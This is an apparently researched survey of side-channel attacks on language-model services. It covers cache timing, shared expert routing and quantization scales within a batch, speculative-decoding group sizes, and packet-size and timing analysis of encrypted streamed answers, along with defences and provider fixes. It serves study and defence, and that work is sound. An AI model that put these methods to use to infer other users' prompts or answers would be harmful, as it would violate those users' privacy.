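On the Azure traffic, an analysis done after the runs found that the attacker missed 1 of 733 cached texts. Given the first section's upper bound of 0.61% on the false-positive rate, at least 62% of the texts the attacker labels as cached are labeled correctly when 1 candidate in 100 is cached, and at least 14% when 1 in 1,000 is.

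Those figures are for a direct connection to the server. When Sun and Xiao put an ordinary encrypting proxy in front of it and moved the customers to another machine, the advantage was still 0.88 to 0.98, but the false-positive rate rose to between 2.5% and 2.9%. They did not find the cause. At that rate, fewer than 30% of positive answers would be right if one candidate in 100 were cached, and fewer than 4% if one in 1,000 were. Commercial services usually have a similar layer in front of their engines, so these numbers are probably more realistic for a blind search.

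The attack is more useful against someone the attacker already knows something about. In another test, a victim asked questions of an assistant that looked up passages from 48 Wikipedia articles. The attacker knew when the victim asked and had four candidate passages, one of which the assistant had retrieved first. The attacker picked the right one in 97% of cases when the server was idle and 85% when it was at half capacity, compared with 25% by chance. Although the passages were public, knowing which one the assistant retrieved reveals what the question was about.

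### More servers, heavier load and other hardware

Large services spread requests over many servers, so the attack depends on how the router assigns them. The table gives the attacker's advantage when other users' traffic takes up a quarter and half of capacity.

| Setting | Text length in tokens | Quarter of capacity | Half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 servers, router follows the cache | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
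| 2 servers, router follows the cache | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 4 servers, router follows the cache | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 4 servers, router follows the cache | 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 2 servers, router takes them in turn | 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 servers, router takes them in turn | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 1 server, H100 GPU | 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1 server, 70-billion-parameter model | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

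Most of these figures come from about 30 to 75 trials each with and without the text in the cache, so small differences mean little. For example, four servers probably do not really leak more at half of capacity than at a quarter.

A router that sends each prompt to the server already holding its beginning also sends the attacker's probe to the victim's server. If the router ignores the cache and uses the servers in turn, a single probe often misses that server. With four servers, the probe reached the right one in only 13% of trials. An attacker who tested every server recovered an advantage of 0.34 to 0.84, depending on the number of servers and the length of the text. Ignoring the cache also slows the service for honest users, because their requests miss their stored text as often as the probe does.

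With a single server at three quarters of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98. The measurement still worked, but other users' text had sometimes pushed the victim's text out of the cache. This happened in 26% to 32% of trials when the cache was 94% full, and in 2% to 11% when it was about half full. The attacker's own requests can also push text out. With the 70-billion-parameter model, they overloaded the engine and often evicted the text they were meant to detect, which largely explains that model's low figure. A provider that guarantees to keep cached text for a set time would remove this obstacle for the attacker.

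Hardware affects detection mainly through the token budget for each step. In these tests, vLLM's default budget was 2,048 tokens on the L40S and 8,192 on the larger GPUs. With a larger budget, a short text makes up a smaller part of each step and is harder to detect. On RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, the advantage for 1,024-token texts was between 0.14 and 0.45.

The attack only lets an attacker infer whether particular content is in the cache, and the researchers ran it only on their own servers. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao found no sign beyond measurement noise that requests to the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini APIs reveal one another's load.

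### Mixture-of-experts models and competition within a batch

Requests in a batch normally use the same model weights but keep their data separate, so one customer's text can delay another's answer without affecting its content. Researchers have found two optimizations that break this separation and leak information through the output, which an attacker can observe without measuring response times.

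One involves mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router decides which of them process each token. Under the standard method, token choice, the router considers only the token itself, as *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) explains. Under expert choice, each expert instead picks the tokens that score highest for it from the whole batch, up to a fixed number:

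places per expert = tokens in the batch × average experts per token ÷ number of experts

With 1,000 tokens, eight experts and an average of one expert per token, each expert processes 125 tokens and skips the rest. Whether an expert processes one customer's token therefore depends partly on other customers' tokens, and this affects the customer's answer.

*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) shows how an attacker can use this competition to read a victim's text. When the attacker guesses a token correctly, the guess gets exactly the same score as the victim's token, and the way the software breaks the tie visibly affects the attacker's output. The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages, using up to about 100 queries per token on average.

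Each message was a single common English word, which the attacker spelled out from an alphabet of 27 characters. The experiment used the first two layers of Mixtral-8x7B, with the router switched to expert choice and some internal values rounded so that ties would occur. The attacker had a full copy of the model, decided where both parties' text went in the batch, and could have the victim's text processed alongside its own repeatedly. A customer of a service that runs an open model might have a copy of the model, but normally could not control positions in the batch or have the victim's text reprocessed.

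Yona and colleagues called their attack infeasible against real systems. For each guess, the attacker has to work out which combination of experts processed the token. Two layers of eight experts allow 65,536 combinations, and each additional layer multiplies that number by 256.

Expert choice is still poorly suited to chatbots, because ranking all the tokens of a text requires tokens that the model hasn't generated yet. Some designs avoid this by ranking the current tokens of different conversations against each other, so one customer's tokens can still affect how another's are processed. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) lists privacy as one drawback of these designs and proposes comparing each token's score with a stored cutoff instead, so that tokens no longer compete for places when the model is in use.

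### Quantamination: a shared rounding scale

The more recent leak comes from quantization, which saves memory and time by rounding a model's numbers to fewer bits. For 8-bit whole numbers, the engine divides the range between the smallest and largest value into 255 equal steps:

step size = (largest value − smallest value) ÷ 255

With dynamic quantization, the engine calculates this range while it processes the requests. If it uses one range for the whole batch, a large value in one customer's data makes the rounding coarser for everyone. Suppose the attacker's values run from −1 to 1. Processed alone, they are rounded in steps of about 0.008, so 0.5 becomes 0.502. If they share a batch with a victim's values that run from −3 to 3, the step size triples and 0.5 becomes 0.494. These differences affect the probabilities the attacker receives with its answer.

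*Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these differences are enough to identify the victim's tokens. The attacker knew which model was running, shared a batch with only the victim, and saw the log probability of its own most likely next token. It could also run its own copy of the model to check which candidate token would produce the same log probability. The attack targeted the decode phase, so in practice it would mostly expose the victim's answer as the model generates it.

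The researchers report that 99.6% to 100% of tokens were correct, but they left out every attempt that exceeded a four-hour limit.

| Model (parameters) | Victim's text | Attempts finished, out of 100 | Candidates tested per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (1 million) | Children's stories | 100 | 424 |
| TinyStories (1 million) | Wikipedia | 12 | 8,095 |
| TinyStories (1 million) | News | 8 | 7,489 |
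| Pythia (70 million) | Wikipedia | 96 | 1,343 |
| SmolLM2 (135 million) | Wikipedia | 88 | 985 |

Attempts timed out mostly when the model predicted the victim's text poorly, a problem that also limited the cache attacks. Foerster and colleagues argue that this matters less here because a model predicts its own answers well. However, the texts were at most 20 tokens long, and the largest of the three models is less than a fiftieth the size of the 8-billion-parameter model in the queueing tests.

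These assumptions are weaker than those of the mixture-of-experts attack, since a customer can know which open model a service runs and some APIs return log probabilities. Sharing a batch with only one other person is much less realistic. In a larger batch, the attacker would have to fill every place except the victim's or cope with the effects of strangers' data. With a closed model, the attacker would also need batches containing only its own requests to test its guesses.

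Providers can remove the leak completely by giving each token its own scale, which according to Foerster and colleagues is often more accurate and can be faster on modern GPUs. Most language model engines already did this for 8-bit integers. The main exception was vLLM's online mode for FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, which used one scale for the whole batch by default. SGLang offered a similar mode as an option. According to vLLM's current documentation, *Online Quantization*, the basic FP8 scheme still generally uses one scale, but the model's linear layers use a scale per token on some GPUs, including Nvidia's Ada and Hopper generations. The stated reason is performance, but the change also narrows the leak on widely used hardware such as the L40S and H100.

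Other evidence suggests that shared scales are common outside the big engines. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) built a tool that traces whether one user's data can reach another's output. They ran it on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face in ONNX, a format for exchanging models. It found a leak through dynamic quantization in 269 of them and proved 361 free of leaks within a batch, for the input sizes tested. Küchler and colleagues consider the leak potentially difficult to exploit. Shumailov co-wrote this paper and the two on batch attacks, so the three are not fully independent.

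Noise is also an obstacle on real services. When Foerster and colleagues sent the same short prompt 20 times through the gateway OpenRouter, with random sampling supposedly turned off, the log probabilities varied between replies. The attack depends on detecting very small differences in these values, and the researchers did not test whether it would work despite this variation.

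## Experiments on speculative decoding

An attacker has to run requests on the victim's server to exploit leaks from queues and batches. Speculative decoding can leak information even to an attacker who sends no requests, because the words of an answer affect when each part of it arrives. In most of these experiments, the observer only records encrypted packets on their way to the victim.

### How an answer breaks into groups

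Each cycle of drafting and checking yields a group of tokens. If the draft has three tokens, the group contains between one and four tokens, because the main model always adds one of its own.

The size of the group depends on how well the draft method predicts the main model. *Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) explains that, under the standard rule, the average chance of accepting a drafted token equals the overlap between the two models' probabilities. If the main model gives "soap" a probability of 0.7 and "water" 0.3, while the draft model gives each 0.5, the overlap is the sum of the smaller probability for each word, 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The main model therefore accepts 80% of drafts at that position. The overlap tends to be large for stock phrases and small for rare names. A rejection also discards everything drafted after it, so one hard word can shorten the group.

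This invented example has two answers of 12 tokens each. One gives standard advice on washing hands, and the other describes a rare disorder that the draft model has little information about.

| Answer | Tokens in each group | Cycles | Time at 30 milliseconds a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing hands | 4, 4, 4 | 3 | 90 milliseconds |
| Rare disorder | 1, 2, 1, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 | 8 | 240 milliseconds |

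An observer who cannot read either answer still sees three large bursts for one and eight small bursts for the other. A real answer has hundreds of tokens, so its sequence of group sizes is much more distinctive.

### Timing attacks on open and commercial systems

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) tested whether an observer could infer what a user is discussing from the time between packets. They ran open software, where they knew which inference technique was in use, and recorded traffic from OpenAI's and Anthropic's services without knowing which technique those services used.

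The researchers tested five techniques on their own server that generate predictable text faster, including standard speculative decoding. After recording example replies from the same system, a passive observer could almost always tell whether a user had asked for 50 random numbers or the first 50 numbers in order. In a more realistic test, simulated users discussed either medical symptoms or programming. After ten messages, the observer identified the topic with 89.5% to 99.8% accuracy, depending on the technique, compared with 50% for guessing.

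The same open systems leaked more to an active attacker, who can add text to the victim's prompt and time the replies but cannot read the prompt or the replies. A company whose application passes a user's private text to another company's model might be in this position. By timing replies to 100 variations of the same secret prompt, the attacker could always tell which of 1,000 known questions the prompt contained.

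Another active attack targeted a secret number in the prompt by measuring the delay before the second token, which is longer when the main model rejects the first drafted token. In 97.2% of cases with a 7-billion-parameter main model, and 99.3% with a 70-billion-parameter one, this delay showed whether a guess at the number's first digit was correct. The paper's abstract mentions phone and credit card numbers, but this experiment used only numbers from 1 to 1,000.

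Carlini and Nasr used only passive attacks against the commercial services. They first compared three versions of GPT-4. The June 2023 version answered easy and hard questions at the same speed, while the April 2024 version was twice as fast on the easy ones. With GPT-3.5, the observer distinguished the two requests for numbers with 94.7% accuracy. In the same test on Claude 3 Opus, accuracy was initially only 60%, because the server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. It rose to 100% once the observer used packet sizes to estimate the number of tokens.

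The ChatGPT website was harder to attack. A classifier using packet times and sizes separated medical from programming questions with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. It identified the answer's language from ten options about 49% of the time. The topic test used only 40 different questions, each sent 20 times, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize those questions rather than their topics.

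These results show that the speed of the commercial models depended on the text, but not that speculative decoding was the cause, since the companies had not said how they served the models. The patterns also changed over time. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5 worked for about a month and then suddenly did no better than guessing, while accuracy on GPT-4 declined gradually and accuracy on Claude stayed high. An observer would therefore need fairly recent recordings of some services.

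### Identifying a question from packet sizes

Network delays blur timing but do not change how much data a server sends. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used the size of each group of tokens rather than timing. They have since revised the paper, and the current version covers four drafting methods.

The victim asked a medical chatbot one of 50 questions about diseases. The observer knew all 50 and had recorded up to 30 answers to each from the same system. The table shows how often a classifier picked the right question at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses among likely tokens. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

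| Method | Source of the drafts | Main model | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Text retrieved from a datastore | Vicuna 7B | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | Llama 2 7B | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Word sequences the model generated earlier | TinyLlama 1.1B | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The main model's internal features | Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 24.0% |

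At higher temperatures, the same question gets a different answer each time, so the observer's recordings are less useful. REST is the exception because its drafts come from a fixed store and its patterns were very pronounced.

The EAGLE test is the closest to a real service. It ran on vLLM on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the user. On the same server, a classifier that used only packet timing, as in the earlier attacks, reached at most 14.4% accuracy, and 6.4% under heavy load. The size attack was just as accurate under load, but Wei and colleagues simulated the load instead of creating it. In this set-up, their attack also used arrival times to group packets by cycle, so real congestion could make it less accurate too.

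### Why equal-sized tokens still leak

Padding every token to the same length stops packet sizes from revealing the length of individual tokens, but it does not hide how many tokens the main model accepted. If a service padded each token in the invented example to 20 bytes, the hand-washing answer would arrive in three groups of 80 bytes, and the other answer in groups of 20, 40, 20, 20, 60, 20, 40 and 20 bytes. An observer could divide by 20 to recover the exact token counts. Padding also removes some noise, since long words no longer make a small group look large.

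Wei and colleagues tested this remedy on two of the methods. At a temperature of 0.3, the observer still identified about 80% of the questions with BiLD and 40% to 50% with LADE. At a temperature of 1.0, it identified about 30% with BiLD and 20% with LADE. Sending each token in its own packet does not solve the problem either, because packets from the same group arrive close together. A service has to make all groups look the same size or send tokens on a schedule that does not depend on the groups.

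### How much the observer must already know

In the tests with 50 questions, every question the victim asked was on the observer's list. This might be realistic for a chatbot that answers a fixed menu of questions, which is the situation the paper describes, but not for a general assistant.

Accuracy fell sharply when Wei and colleagues relaxed this condition. When the victim asked the same questions in different words, the observer identified at most 40% with REST, 20% with BiLD and 18.8% with LADE. In another test, the observer trained on a separate list of common diseases without knowing which ones the victim would ask about. Accuracy was 35% to 36% with REST and 23% to 25% with the other two methods, but a guess only had to be a disease that a language model judged to have similar symptoms to the real one. Random guesses scored 6% by the same standard.

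The group sizes therefore carry some information about the subject of an answer as well as its exact wording, but the observer would still be wrong about most patients. Of the four methods, the paper tested only EAGLE on a production serving engine, and it reports neither of these harder tests for EAGLE.

Another problem is that the classifier always outputs one of its 50 questions, even when the user asked something else. If one user question in ten were on the list, the EAGLE attack would correctly identify fewer than 8% of all questions, even at its best accuracy of 77.6%. An observer could try to discard unfamiliar patterns, but the experiments do not measure how well that would work.

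### Secrets inside the drafts

With REST, an ordinary user can also learn something about the provider's data. REST looks up text in its datastore that matches the answer so far and uses the continuation as a draft. Any drafted token that the main model accepts must be in the datastore, so a user who can see which tokens arrived together can tell which phrases the datastore contains.

Wei and colleagues filled the datastore with 120,000 conversations with ChatGPT and extracted more than 25 tokens per second. In three hours, they recovered about 200,000 different sequences. A company that filled a datastore with its customers' conversations could expose those conversations to other customers.

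The number of sequences is a poor measure of how many secrets leaked, though, because the main model has to accept a token before the attacker can learn that it was in the store. The attack therefore works best on text that the model can be led to write, and a random account number is much harder to extract than a common phrase. Providers can avoid the leak by drafting only from public data, as the paper recommends.

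Speculative decoding can also expose secrets to the cloud provider when a user's own device writes the drafts and sends them to the cloud for checking. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes tests in which a six-digit code never appeared in an answer, but all six digits reached the cloud in rejected drafts in 5 of 48 sessions. The provider can read the secret in the drafts without measuring time or packet sizes.

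### What it costs to hide the groups

Wei and colleagues tested padding and grouping at a temperature of 0.8, with an observer who knew all 50 questions. For grouping, the table gives the lowest accuracy across two sets of questions.

| Defence | LADE | REST | BiLD | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 100% | 49.2% | None |
| Send the tokens from 20 cycles together | 9.2% | 52% | 11.2% | Text appears in larger, less frequent pieces |
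| Add up to 48 random bytes to each packet | 3.6% | 27.2% | 4.8% | 5 to 8 times as many bytes of text |
| Pad the text in each packet to 1,024 bytes | 3.2% | 2% | 2% | About 230 times as many bytes of text |

Padding to a fixed size reduces the attack to roughly the level of guessing. The 230-fold increase in bandwidth excludes the formatting that services send with each piece of text. Carlini and Nasr found that Claude wrapped each token in about 150 bytes of formatting. With that formatting included, padding the text to 1,024 bytes would make the packets about eight times as large, and random padding would add only about 15%. Even an eightfold increase is small next to the data in a video call, so I think bandwidth is a weak argument against padding.

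Carlini and Nasr proposed sending one token at fixed intervals instead, with an empty message whenever no token is ready. In their calculations from GPT-4o's response times, sending a message every 10 milliseconds added almost no delay but increased traffic by 50% to 300%. Sending one every 80 milliseconds added less than 10% to the traffic and delayed each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. Fixed intervals hide the timing of the groups, but the service would still need to pad the messages to hide the length of each token.

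### Newer drafting methods and live services

Speculative decoding is now common. According to *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), Google reports using it for AI Overviews in its search engine and for its Gemma 4 models, and vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's serving software support it.

Two studies from 2025 looked for traces of speculative decoding in live services. In one, Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) used packet times and sizes to infer the length of each token and whether the server had produced it using an optimization such as speculative decoding. From these two signals, they inferred private attributes in medical and financial applications with 71% to 92% accuracy on a vLLM service and 50% to 90% on ChatGPT. Because the figures combine both signals, they don't show how much information speculative decoding alone leaked.

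Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the number of tokens per group separately in *NetEcho*. They trained classifiers on thousands of recordings from each service and tried to identify which of ten medical or legal topics a conversation concerned. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. DeepSeek's service used multi-token prediction, in which the model itself drafts several tokens ahead.

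| System | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chatbot | 73.3% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek API | 72.6% | 53.8% |
| vLLM with speculative decoding (two set-ups) | 76.5% and 77.7% | 60.9% and 64.9% |
| GPT-4o API | 11.0% | 10.1% |

The DeepSeek result is the best evidence that drafting leaks information in a deployed service. The observer did not need a list of exact questions, but did know the ten topics in advance, and the medical questions followed a fixed format. With GPT-4o, 98% of packets contained two tokens, and counting the tokens in each packet revealed almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI either used further optimizations or deliberately rearranged the packets. Token lengths in the GPT-4o service still revealed the topic.

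Drafting methods have changed since these tests. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) already cites a fourth version of EAGLE. Better drafts do not necessarily leak more or less. A perfect draft method would leak nothing through group sizes, because every group would be full, but real methods still predict some text much less accurately than other text. When Jones and colleagues took documents to be summarized and added text designed to defeat EAGLE-3, the main model needed up to 3.2 times as many passes per token. They studied slowdowns, not privacy, but the result shows that a prompt's content can still strongly affect the timing of the answer.

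None of this work isolates the speculative decoding leak in a current commercial model. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that the timing of cloud services' encrypted responses varies with the type of prompt, but its measurements cannot separate token generation time from the effects of serving and packaging the tokens.

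## Studies of encrypted streaming traffic

Drafting affects the size and timing of the packets in a streamed answer, but so do token length and generation speed. A service that does not use drafting therefore still exposes a pattern to someone watching the network. Watching requires no account, but most of the attacks below rely on example recordings, which an attacker can make with an ordinary account.

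### What encryption leaves visible

Most AI services encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web pages. TLS hides what a message contains but largely preserves its length:

size of the encrypted message = size of the original message + a constant

Microsoft explains that block ciphers slightly obscure the length of the data by rounding it up, for example to a multiple of 16 bytes. The stream ciphers that many connections use do not round it.

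Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example from a streamed answer about Portugal. The packet carrying the token "Port" was 95 bytes long, and the next, carrying "ug", was 93. Subtracting the fixed 91 bytes of overhead leaves four and two, the number of letters in each token. Geoff McDonald of Microsoft told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2025) that English tokens usually have one to seven characters, so their lengths vary enough to form a pattern.

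Encryption also leaves arrival times unchanged, so a stronger cipher would hide neither signal. To hide them, the service has to change what it sends or when it sends it.

### Reconstructing answers from token lengths

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, tried to turn a sequence of token lengths back into text. Many sentences fit any one sequence. Even the pattern "She has a [four-letter noun] and a [five-letter noun]" fits nearly 800,000 sentences using common English nouns. But chatbots repeat themselves, especially in their opening sentences, so the researchers trained language models on GPT-4's answers to pick the most likely text.

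The conference version of the paper reports that the attack accurately reconstructed 27% of answers and correctly identified the topic of 53%. The preprint gave 29% and 55%, and its detailed results show that these rates apply to the first sentence of each answer. For whole answers, the attack identified the topic in 38% and came close to the original text in 5.5%.

Weiss and colleagues also set a generous standard for a correct topic, counting a reconstruction as successful if its similarity score exceeded 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. The attack reconstructed a sentence about alcohol's effect on liver function as one about its effect on sleep, which passed with a score of 0.66. It recovered the stock phrasing but got the medical detail wrong. This kind of error is probably common because stock phrasing is the easiest part to predict.

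On live traffic, the attack found the topic of the first sentence in 38% of cases on the ChatGPT website and 41% on Microsoft's Copilot. When the services grouped some tokens together, the rates fell to 36% and 30%, respectively. The rate was 18% on OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. The attacker also needed examples of the right writing style, since a model trained on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's answers succeeded only 5% of the time. Of the 16 services in the preprint's survey, 11 leaked token lengths, three possibly did, and Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot did not.

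Cloudflare, which runs network infrastructure and AI services, reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy "varied immensely" with other prompts and models. It also pointed out that the attacker cannot check a reconstruction against the real answer, so a fluent but wrong sentence looks the same as a correct one.

Weiss and colleagues proposed adding random padding, sending tokens in larger groups, or sending the whole answer at once. In March 2024, Cloudflare added a field of random length to every streamed message, which customers' software can ignore. Other providers have since used padding or grouping. *SkillWatermark* (2026), a study of traffic from AI agents, describes the original reconstruction attack as ineffective under current conditions.

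### What the total length reveals

Sending the answer all at once hides the individual tokens, but an observer can still see its total size and how long it took. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) tested what these totals reveal to a network observer who knows the application's task and has profiled the application beforehand.

In translation, total message sizes and response time can reveal the language. A model's tokenizer splits some languages into many more tokens than others, and each token takes roughly the same time to generate. Dividing the answer's size by its response time therefore gives a rough measure of text size per token, which differs between languages. The answer's size relative to the request's size is a second clue.

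The researchers ran three open translation models on a cloud server in Oregon and timed them from Ohio. An observer who knew the source language and timed 50 translations from the same user identified the target language with an average precision of 76% to 83%. Precision was 100% for Chinese and Russian but 52% to 68% for Spanish, because several European languages have similar profiles. The server handled one request at a time, so the timings had unusually little noise.

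Response length can also reveal how a model classified a text, because a model that explains its labels may write longer explanations for one label than for another. With GPT-4o, an observer could infer the label from the number of tokens in 87% of cases, compared with about half by guessing. The prompts in this test included examples that increased the difference in length. Using only response times measured over the internet, the observer was right 75% of the time.

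Response time predicted length much less reliably for GPT-4o, the commercial service, than for the open models. The correlation between response time and the number of tokens was 0.37 for GPT-4o and at least 0.987 for the open models. GPT-4o's time per token could more than double between measurements, and the observer reached 75% only by tracking the service's current speed at the same time.

Hiding the total length by making every translation take as long as those in the slowest language would have increased the average time by 93% for one of the three models and by about 13% for the other two. Asking for a 60-word explanation added much less overhead but was unreliable. It cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 88% to 62% and made no real difference on Google's Gemma 2.

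### Whisper Leak: finding one topic among many

A surveillance system may not need to recover text. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked whether an observer could pick out conversations on one chosen topic from the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted messages in each answer. They tested 28 models from major providers.

The topic was the legality of money laundering. A language model wrote 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to launder money?", and the researchers sent each version 100 times to every model. For background, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They then trained classifiers to separate the two groups and tested them on 20 versions of the question that were not used in training.

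The paper scores the classifiers by average precision and gives about 50% as the score for guessing. Its text says the classifiers scored above 98% on 17 of the 28 models, but its table of results lists 13 models at 98.0% or higher and 17 above 97%. The lowest score was 71%, on Amazon's Nova Lite. Scores on Google's three Gemini models were 82% to 84%.

These scores are high, but the task was narrow. The money-laundering questions were mostly paraphrases of each other and probably drew similar answers, so the classifiers may have learned to recognize one familiar answer rather than a topic. Random Quora questions are also rarely about financial crime. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether an observer could tell a question about money laundering from one about tax evasion, or recognize the topic in the middle of a long conversation.

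McDonald and Bar Or recorded single questions from cloud machines, without the other traffic of a home or office. They argue that real attackers might get better results than the test did by collecting more data or observing the same person repeatedly. In a larger collection of 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o, the scores kept rising as the classifiers got more training data, but they did not test longer conversations or repeated observation.

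### The estimate for rare conversations

A surveillance system would look for rare conversations, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated the results for 10,000 unrelated conversations to every one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, they estimate that an observer could catch 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision (no false alarms). For eight of those models, the observer could catch half.

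The 100% precision comes from a much smaller test than the 10,000-to-1 ratio suggests. The paper does not state how many background conversations the test included, but its other figures imply about 2,340, a fifth of the total. In a test of that size, a single false alarm would lower the precision at that ratio from 100% to 10.5% for an observer who catches half of the targets. The paper reports exactly 10.5% for four models.

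Zero false alarms in 2,340 conversations is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.13%. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce about 13 false alarms. If the observer catches 20% of the conversations about money laundering, only about 1.5% of the flagged conversations would be on that topic. The results are compatible with any share from 1.5% to 100%, and determining the actual share would take tens of thousands of background conversations for each model.

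The paper recommends a "conservative interpretation" of these projections. Microsoft's public summary includes a similar caveat, but also says that an internet provider or government agency "could reliably identify" people asking about sensitive topics. The test does not support that claim for the general population. The risk is more credible for someone already under suspicion, because the topic then makes up a larger share of the monitored conversations.

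### Padding, grouping and injected packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. The results below are for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

| Defence | How they tested it | Score without | Score with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text added to each message | New recordings from Microsoft's Azure cloud | 97.5% | 92.9% | Somewhat more data |
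| Five tokens sent together | Simulation on OpenAI recordings | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger pieces |
| Fake packets injected at random times | Simulation on OpenAI recordings | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2 to 3 times as much traffic |

Grouping tokens worked much better for most of the other models tested, and the paper does not explain why GPT-4o mini was an exception. But groups of that size do not always prevent the attack. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models already sent an average of 4.4 tokens per message, and the attack still scored 99% against them.

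Injected packets also had uneven effects. They cut the score of a classifier that used only packet sizes from 90% to 72% on xAI's Grok 3 mini, but left it at about 81% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their advantage is that they don't delay real tokens.

The effect of padding is hard to judge from one before-and-after comparison. In the main experiment, the same type of classifier scored 91.3% on the same Azure model without padding. Scores on the two sets of unpadded recordings therefore differed by about six percentage points, more than the 4.6-point difference between padded and unpadded traffic in the new test.

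Even so, McDonald and Bar Or consider the remaining risk on Azure too small to be practical with current techniques. This is compatible with the score of 92.9% because that score comes from a test in which the target topic was common. In the estimate for rare conversations, even the unpadded Azure model, with a best score of 93.4%, gave a precision of only 1.5% at a 20% detection rate, so about 98 of every 100 people flagged would be false positives. Padding may well protect the general public from mass searches but offer less protection to someone the observer already has reason to watch.

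### Why timing remains when sizes are hidden

Random padding hides the length of each token but does little to hide the length of the whole answer. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 35 random characters to every token. This obscures the length of a single four-letter token. Over a 400-token answer of about 1,800 characters, however, the total padding is close to its expected value, so an observer who knows the average padding per token can subtract it and estimate the answer's length, typically to within 200 characters.

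Padding every message to the same size would remove that clue, but the observer could still count the messages and time the gaps between them. Those gaps depend on how fast the model generates text and how the service packages it. The table shows how well the best Whisper Leak classifier for each signal did with that signal alone.

| Model | Tokens per message | Sizes only | Times only | Best score overall |
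|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100% | 64% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99% | 67% | 99% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 80% | 80% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 79% | 83% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 82% | 83% | 84% |

Timing alone would give an attacker only a weak signal against Mistral's model, so padding should remove most of that model's leak. Padding would help less with the Gemini models, where message times revealed slightly more than message sizes even though each message carried many tokens.

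*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* found a similar overlap between packet sizes and timing in September 2026. Its classifiers used the answer's packets to predict which of six kinds of task a prompt contained, such as summarizing or writing code. They were right 67% of the time with all the signals, 59% without packet sizes, and 60% without timing, compared with 17% for guessing. Because the two signals partly overlap, hiding one lowers the observer's accuracy less than that signal's accuracy on its own would suggest.

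To hide the timing as well, a service would have to send messages on a schedule that does not depend on the text, such as the fixed intervals that Carlini and Nasr proposed. It would also have to keep sending after short answers end, to hide their total duration. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) cites a comparable defence for web browsing, Walkie-Talkie (2017), which reshaped bursts of packets to make traffic from pairs of websites look alike. It used about 31% more bandwidth and increased the delay by 34%.

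### Which providers changed their services

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and published in November. By then, four had deployed fixes, in addition to Cloudflare's earlier one.

| Provider | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Random padding for its own models and for traffic through its gateway | March 2024 |
| OpenAI | Random padding in streamed API responses | August 2025 |
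| xAI | A fix that the paper does not describe | August 2025 |
| Mistral | Random padding | September 2025 |
| Microsoft | Random padding for models on Azure | October 2025 |

Some other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied. The paper does not name them. The study also covered models served by Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Groq and Lambda, and the paper lists no fix for any of these companies. Some already had a degree of protection because they grouped tokens, probably for efficiency.

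All of the main scores predate the fixes, and the paper compares results before and after a deployed fix only for Azure. OpenAI's API includes the protective random characters by default, but customers who trust the network can leave them out to save bandwidth, according to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*.

Microsoft advises people worried about this kind of surveillance to avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a virtual private network (VPN), or choose providers that have introduced fixes. It also suggests turning streaming off, which removes the pattern of individual messages but still exposes the total length and response time that Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie exploited.

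### Applications that undo the padding

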